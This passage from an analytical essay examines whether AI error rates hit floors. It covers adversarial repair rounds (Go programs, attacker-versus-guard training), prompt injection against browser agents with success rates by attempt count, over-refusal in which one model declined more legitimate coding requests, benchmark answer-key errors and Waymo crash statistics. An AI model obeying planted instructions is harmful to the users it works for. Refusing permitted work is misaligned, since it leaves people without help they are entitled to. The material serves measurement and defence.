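The three targeted rounds cut the failure rate from 28.8% to 25.1%, a gain of 0.06 nines. This was still better than reusing the general examples, which stopped helping by the second round and did harm after the third. Without the answer-key check, the second targeted round gained 0.1 points instead of 1.8, presumably because the model was learning from wrong answers.

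Four rounds are too few to tell whether accuracy would have stopped near 75% or kept rising slowly. The limit may also depend on the model, since a version with 0.6 billion parameters gained only 0.7 points in the second round. *RePair* (2026) reports a similar slowdown in a system that matches pictures with captions. The system's accuracy at finding the right caption rose by 0.38 points in one round and 0.09 in the next.

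### When an opponent looks for the failures

An opponent searches for failures that ordinary users would come across only by accident. Suppose repairs have left ten faults in a model, each affecting a different one in a million prompts. Users then see one failure in 100,000 prompts. An opponent needs to find only one fault and can then exploit it every time. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound does not hold here, because it assumes a stable pattern of use, which an opponent deliberately changes.

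*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeated rounds of repair failed to protect a leading Go program from new opponents. Go should favour defenders, because programs play it far better than people and an opponent can only make legal moves. For nine rounds, the researchers alternately trained an opponent to beat the program and trained the program to resist it. By the end, the program lost only a few percent of its games against the opponents it had trained on.

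They then trained a new opponent, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program, and it won 81% of their games. The opponent exploited a variation of the same weakness, one that people can easily learn to defend against. It won 4% of games when the program looked further ahead, but the last opponent from the nine rounds still won 42% against a program that looked much further ahead.

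Several experiments from 2026 applied the same idea to language models, which, unlike a Go program, are generative. The attackers tried to get harmful replies, and the defenders learned to refuse. In *CHASE* (2026), three rounds reduced the average harm score on attacks kept out of training from about 0.48 to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the attacking model, which was also learning, the scores were 0.47, 0.24 and 0.22. The last round helped noticeably against fixed attacks but hardly at all against an attacker that had adapted.

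*DARWIN* (2026) trained a guard, a separate model that screens for unsafe material, against an attacker that kept developing new strategies. The guard missed 5.0% of unsafe material on nine benchmarks, compared with 10.4% for a guard trained on a fixed set of attacks. Later guards resisted earlier attackers well, but new kinds of attack still got through.

*MAGIC* (2026) is more encouraging. Its attacker became increasingly hard to improve, and the contest settled into an equilibrium. There may have been few weaknesses left, or this attacker may have been unable to find more. In the Go experiment, three of the nine defended versions seemed unusually strong because the opponents trained against them had done badly, but the final opponent beat those versions too.

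Defence can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks require more computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an earlier study, found that retraining an opponent to beat a defended program took more computation per win. It suggested that much more defensive training might make successful attacks impractical.

### Instructions planted in web pages

This contest is most pressing for agents that read web pages and documents. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a page or document, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repair cycle in which an automated attacker searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that developers can fix them before real attackers exploit them.

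OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, the company still expected quick repairs to keep reducing the risk in practice and making attacks harder.

Measured resistance to attacks improved considerably in 2026. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser test scenarios. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if future attacks resemble the tested ones. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of 0.44 nines.

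An attack's success depends as much on the number of attempts as on the model. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

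### Did an update make GPT-4 worse?

Repairs can also fail by damaging something that used to work. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 answered correctly 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8% over the same period, according to Fortune (2023).

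All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version labeled nearly all of them prime, while the June version labeled nearly all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that the update had changed the usual guess from prime to composite.

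Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. GPT-4 may have done little more in March than check the last digit, since a program that rejected numbers with those endings and called the rest prime would score about 84% on the same test.

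By June GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four. In another task in the revised paper, where skipping the steps mattered more, GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, a drop that is hard to explain as a reversed guess.

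Anyone who kept using the old prompt got worse results, even if a different prompt would have brought back the right answers. Outsiders couldn't tell which change to the model was responsible, so the case doesn't show that a repair caused the damage. Old prompts still need revising. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for a model released in November 2026, covers instructions written for earlier models.

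### What further training makes a model forget

As with reworded questions, an average score can hide losses behind gains. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared individual answers before and after training. They also estimated how many answers would change from right to wrong just because a lucky guess became an unlucky one. For a test with k options, and accuracies a before and b after training, that share is

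(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test both before and after an update, but 12% of its answers have changed from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Luck explains only about 1.3 percentage points of the losses, so the model has forgotten the answers to more than a tenth of the questions without any change in its average score.

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than they had expected from earlier research. Losses were greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved a lot. Larger models tended to forget less. Some apparent forgetting was a change in how the models responded, as with GPT-4. For example, models specialised in programming sometimes answered a question about a US president and then continued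 with code, which made the answer hard to extract.

The training method may matter too. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared training on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. When both methods did similarly well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities significantly better. The model forgot more when training moved its probabilities further from the original ones, and reinforcement learning tended to keep them close.

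Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting with both methods, but they compared existing models whose training differed in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about the effect of the training method. It may also help explain why Zhang and colleagues' model, trained by reinforcement learning, improved on five of six tests unrelated to tools and lost only 0.35 points on the sixth.

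That model may have had a side effect more closely related to the repair. Its accuracy at leaving tools alone when none suited the request rose from 79% to 88%, but its accuracy when a tool was needed fell from 78% to 61%. The 78% and 61% are consistent with a set of only 18 questions, so the drop would be three questions and could be chance.

Developers can also edit a single fact by changing selected weights, without retraining the model. Because a network doesn't store each fact in a separate place, the edit can disturb unrelated answers. It can also miss related ones, because networks can store a fact and its reverse separately. A model edited to name a company's new director may still name the company when asked what the old director runs.

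### Side effects in recent releases

Refusals are the clearest example of how one repair can cause another error. Making a model refuse more often blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, much as penalizing a model for agreeing with users can make it reject valid corrections. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

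A model can avoid the trade-off by getting better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

Other setbacks have no obvious connection to a repair. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models did. Anthropic said that new instructions in the system prompt had largely fixed the problem and that it was working on changes to the training of later models. The instructions apply on Anthropic's own website, but other companies' products can run the same model without them.

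### What regression tests can catch

A regression test checks whether a new version still does what the old one did. It works well for known failures that occur fairly often and have a clear right answer. It can't catch an increase in a type of failure that nobody tests for, as was the case with sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Detecting an increase in rare failures also takes many prompts. A developer needs about 2,300 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 235,000. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate therefore requires about ten times as many prompts to detect a doubling. Running many tests also produces false alarms. With 1,000 separate tests at that level, about 25 will show a significant decline even if nothing has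 changed.

Even when developers compare answers one by one, somebody has to decide which changes matter. In Chen and colleagues' programming test, GPT-4 did worse in June partly because it put extra text around its code. That text would crash a program that ran the whole reply, but a person could ignore it.

A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the card's section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as intended. OpenAI explained that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

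## How one could tell that the limit has been reached

Developers might stop working on a type of error because it has become rare enough for the intended use, or because nothing they try reduces it further. They need a long run of representative trials to show that the error is rare enough. Showing that its rate has stopped falling requires measurements over time, which are easy to misread.

### The rule of three

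Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, and testers try n prompts chosen at random from real use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn). If p were 3/n, this chance would be exp(−3), or 5%. Testers who see no failure in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

3/n

Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a success rate of 99.99%. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total, and if two fail, about 63,000.

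To be likely to pass the test, the model has to be much more reliable than the test can show. If its failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 prompts, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 285,000 prompts, which is almost one and a half nines better.

Repeating the same prompts doesn't help much. A tester who runs 300 prompts 100 times each gets 30,000 answers, but if the model's errors are systematic, finding no errors shows only that it fails on less than 1% of prompts. Checking the answers at two minutes each would also take 1,000 hours.

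### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Some uses need far more than four nines of reliability. Aviation authorities require critical airliner systems to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a complex program meets this standard.

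They used a Bayesian calculation, which combines test results with what the tester believed beforehand. If a tester starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without one is only one half. A billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, would give an even chance of a billion more. By the same rule, if a chatbot has given 30,000 correct answers in a row, there is an even chance that the next 30,000 will all be correct, and a 99% chance for only the next 300.

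Other evidence can help, but it has to be very strong. A tester who can run a program for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million, must practically have believed this before the test. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such a belief. If ten products made by the same method have all met the standard, the expected chance that the next one will is 11/12, or 92%. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate.

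Repairs also make old evidence less useful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, so engineers have to run the program for a long time afterwards to regain confidence in it. Retraining can change a model's answers to any question, and a developer that releases a new version every few months never collects a long record of any one version.

Extremely reliable software can still exist. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from years of use, not from tests before installation. Most uses of language models need far less reliability than aviation does, and a company with enough checkers can test for 99.99% reliability.

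### 271 million miles without a driver

Self-driving cars probably have the longest public record of any learned system that works without constant supervision. Like chatbots, they rely on trained networks and meet many different rare situations.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't show that the cars were safe by test driving them before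 release.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has now almost covered the shorter distance. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly as a commercial taxi service. Waymo compares the number of crashes involving these cars, whoever was at fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

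| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, the table doesn't show whether its cars would pass Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths. It does show a large improvement over human drivers, about 0.75 nines for injuries.

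An independent study of Waymo's earlier record found a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covered about 50 million driverless miles and counted crashes serious enough for people to report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the miles were driven from 2021 to 2024 and that Waymo did worse than people in only one of the four cities, Austin. By June 2026, Waymo's own figures for Austin showed 84% fewer injury crashes, though they use a different measure and cover a longer period.

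The main objection is that Waymo has made the task easier by choosing where its cars may drive. The human figures leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Empty miles probably don't explain much of the result, though, because crashes that set off an airbag were down by 82% too.

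People also help the cars remotely. A car can stop and request help from staff when its software can't determine which lane to take. In his October 2025 interview, Karpathy said companies had moved the person to "somewhere where you can't see them", though he added that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars, maps and remote staff together are safer than average drivers on the streets where they operate, but not that the software would do as well alone or in a snowstorm. This may not matter to a passenger in Phoenix. Chatbot companies could likewise limit a product to the questions they have tested it on and pass the rest to a person.

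It is less clear whether Waymo's crash rate is still falling. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes after 170 million miles, and the same reduction after 221 million and 271 million. But these figures cover all miles since the service began, so they respond slowly to recent changes. Subtracting Waymo's March 2026 figures from those for June leaves about 27 injury crashes in 51 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 up to March.

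The lower crash rate on the new miles looks like progress, but with only 27 crashes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.77. The expected human rate for those miles was also lower, perhaps because the cars drove on easier roads, so the reduction relative to human drivers was again about 83%. The subtraction also assumes that Waymo didn't revise its earlier counts.

Waymo's software may be unable to prevent some of the remaining crashes. Waymo vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected, but they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. These 88 are almost half of the remaining injury crashes. If most of them were other drivers hitting the back of a Waymo, better driving by the Waymo would prevent few of them, and the total would level off well above zero.

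### Fitting a floor

Researchers often look for a floor by fitting a curve to errors measured at several amounts of data. They add a constant c to the power law for learning from more data:

error = c + A · n^(−β)

In this model, the error is a constant floor plus a part that shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. Suppose the error is 8% at first, 5% after the data doubles, and 3.5% after it doubles again. A floor of 2% fits these figures exactly, because the part above the floor halves each time, from 6 to 3 to 1.5 points. A curve with no floor, where the error falls by about a third with each doubling, also fits them to within 0.2 points.

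| Amount of data | Curve with a floor of 2% | Curve with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 16 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 32 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

If the curve with a floor is correct, the error rate will fall only slightly further, whereas if the other is correct, it will halve again and keep falling. The first curve's exact fit is no reason to prefer it, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can nearly always pass through three points.

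A larger test would help, but it would have to be much larger. With 1,000 questions, a measured error rate of 5% is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, far more than the gap between the curves. Testers would need roughly 50,000 questions to distinguish a gap of 0.2 points at that level from chance. After three more doublings of the data, several hundred questions would be enough, but the developer would have to find eight times as much data, which may be too expensive or may not exist.

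### Wrong answer keys

An error in the test can look like an error in the model, as happened when GenEval's program marked correct pictures wrong. If a share b of the questions have a wrong answer key, and the model's true error rate is e, the measured error rate is about

b + (1 − b) · e

If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, and the model is marked wrong on all of those questions, a model whose true error rate falls from 5% to 0.1% appears to improve only from 9.8% to 5.1%. Its errors have fallen fiftyfold, but the measured rate has fallen by less than half and seems to be settling at 5%. A score well above 95% on such a test would be a warning sign, since the model would have to reproduce some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it had trained on them.

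Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such mistakes in samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. Those 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's text gives 5%. One of the removed questions began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty.

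These were minimum figures, because the method misses a faulty question if every model happens to give the expected answer. The share of faulty questions reached 30% or more on the reading tests. One of them asked, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

However, the faulty benchmark questions had also been hiding real errors by the models. Developers tended to retire a benchmark once models scored 90% to 95%, because they assumed that the remaining errors were noise. On most of the benchmarks, no model answered every question correctly even after the corrections. One question described a person who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. These models date from January 2025 or earlier,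 so newer models may not make these particular errors.

### When the best models score alike

A benchmark can also stop showing progress because its top scores are too close together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this in 60 text benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best model, divided it by the statistical uncertainty to get R, and calculated a saturation index:

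exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and close to 0 when the gap between them is much larger than the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (0.7 or more), and 14 of those were very highly saturated (0.9 or more). The highly saturated share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend could be chance. Private test questions didn't seem to prevent saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private.

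The count of 29 depends heavily on how the study measures uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so they treat a test with 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 95% on that test and the fifth-best 93%, the index is 0.89, which counts as high. With all 1,000 questions, it would be 0.03, which counts as low. When the researchers tried other settings, the order of the benchmarks remained similar, but only about a fifth stayed in the same category.

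Even a sound measure of saturation wouldn't show that errors had reached a floor, because it compares models with each other at one time rather than tracking how errors change as developers keep working. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five models that all score 40% would look saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model may end it. Faulty tests can also cause it. They cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions.

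### Limits that come from the task

Some plateaus could be permanent because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the right output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Majumdar proves that a model's output can't contain more information about the right output than the prompt does, however large the model is.

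Suppose there are 16 equally likely answers, which is four bits of uncertainty, and the prompt narrows them down to two. The prompt has removed three of the four bits, so R* is 75%. The best possible model still has to guess between the remaining two and is right only half the time, so R* isn't a success rate.

If the model can ask the user what they meant, the answer supplies the missing information and removes the limit. Majumdar calls such gaps resolvable and includes missing facts that a search could supply. Majumdar's other category is the subjective gap, which no added information can close because the right output depends on taste. As evidence, Majumdar uses the saturation index and finds that top models mostly score alike on writing benchmarks, but well below the maximum. On mathematics benchmarks where they score alike, their scores are nearly perfect.

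The theorem holds, but a subjective gap needn't mean that the model makes errors. Many different poems can satisfy the same reader, and a model that writes any one of them hasn't made an error. Majumdar makes this allowance for code, counting different programs as equally good if they pass the same tests. The low scores on writing could also come from disagreement among the judges or from models that still write badly.

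Training loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. It has a floor because people can continue a sentence in many acceptable ways, so even a perfect model would often fail to predict the exact word. This floor doesn't set a minimum for factual or arithmetical errors.

### Evidence for a floor and evidence for progress

The following observations would count as evidence of a real floor in a failure class:

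- The error rate stays flat through several rounds of targeted data and other changes, on a test large enough to show a fall. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 questions per version for an 80% chance of success.
- People check the remaining failures and confirm that the model is wrong, rather than the answer key.
- Errors fall on published questions but not on fresh variants written after training. The repairs are then covering only single prompts.
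- Developers with different data and designs reach about the same error rate and fail on the same questions. This is weaker evidence if their training data overlap.
- A theorem sets a minimum error rate, and its premises hold for the deployed system. The theorem on invented facts doesn't set one for a product that can search or decline to answer. Majumdar's theorem does limit a product that has to answer an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant.

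Other observations would suggest that further work will keep reducing errors:

- Errors on fresh, carefully checked questions keep falling by a similar factor each time the data doubles.
- A repair also reduces errors in classes that it didn't target.
- A shrinking share of error reports are the only one of their kind, while the team sorts them in the same way and people use the model for the same tasks.
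- Failures become rarer in a fixed setting, such as injury crashes per mile on the same streets.
- A different kind of repair gets past the plateau. Ideogram 4.5, for example, could draw the requested clock times only once it had a drawing of the dials. A developer who had tried only new wording could have mistaken the limit of that method for the limit of the model.
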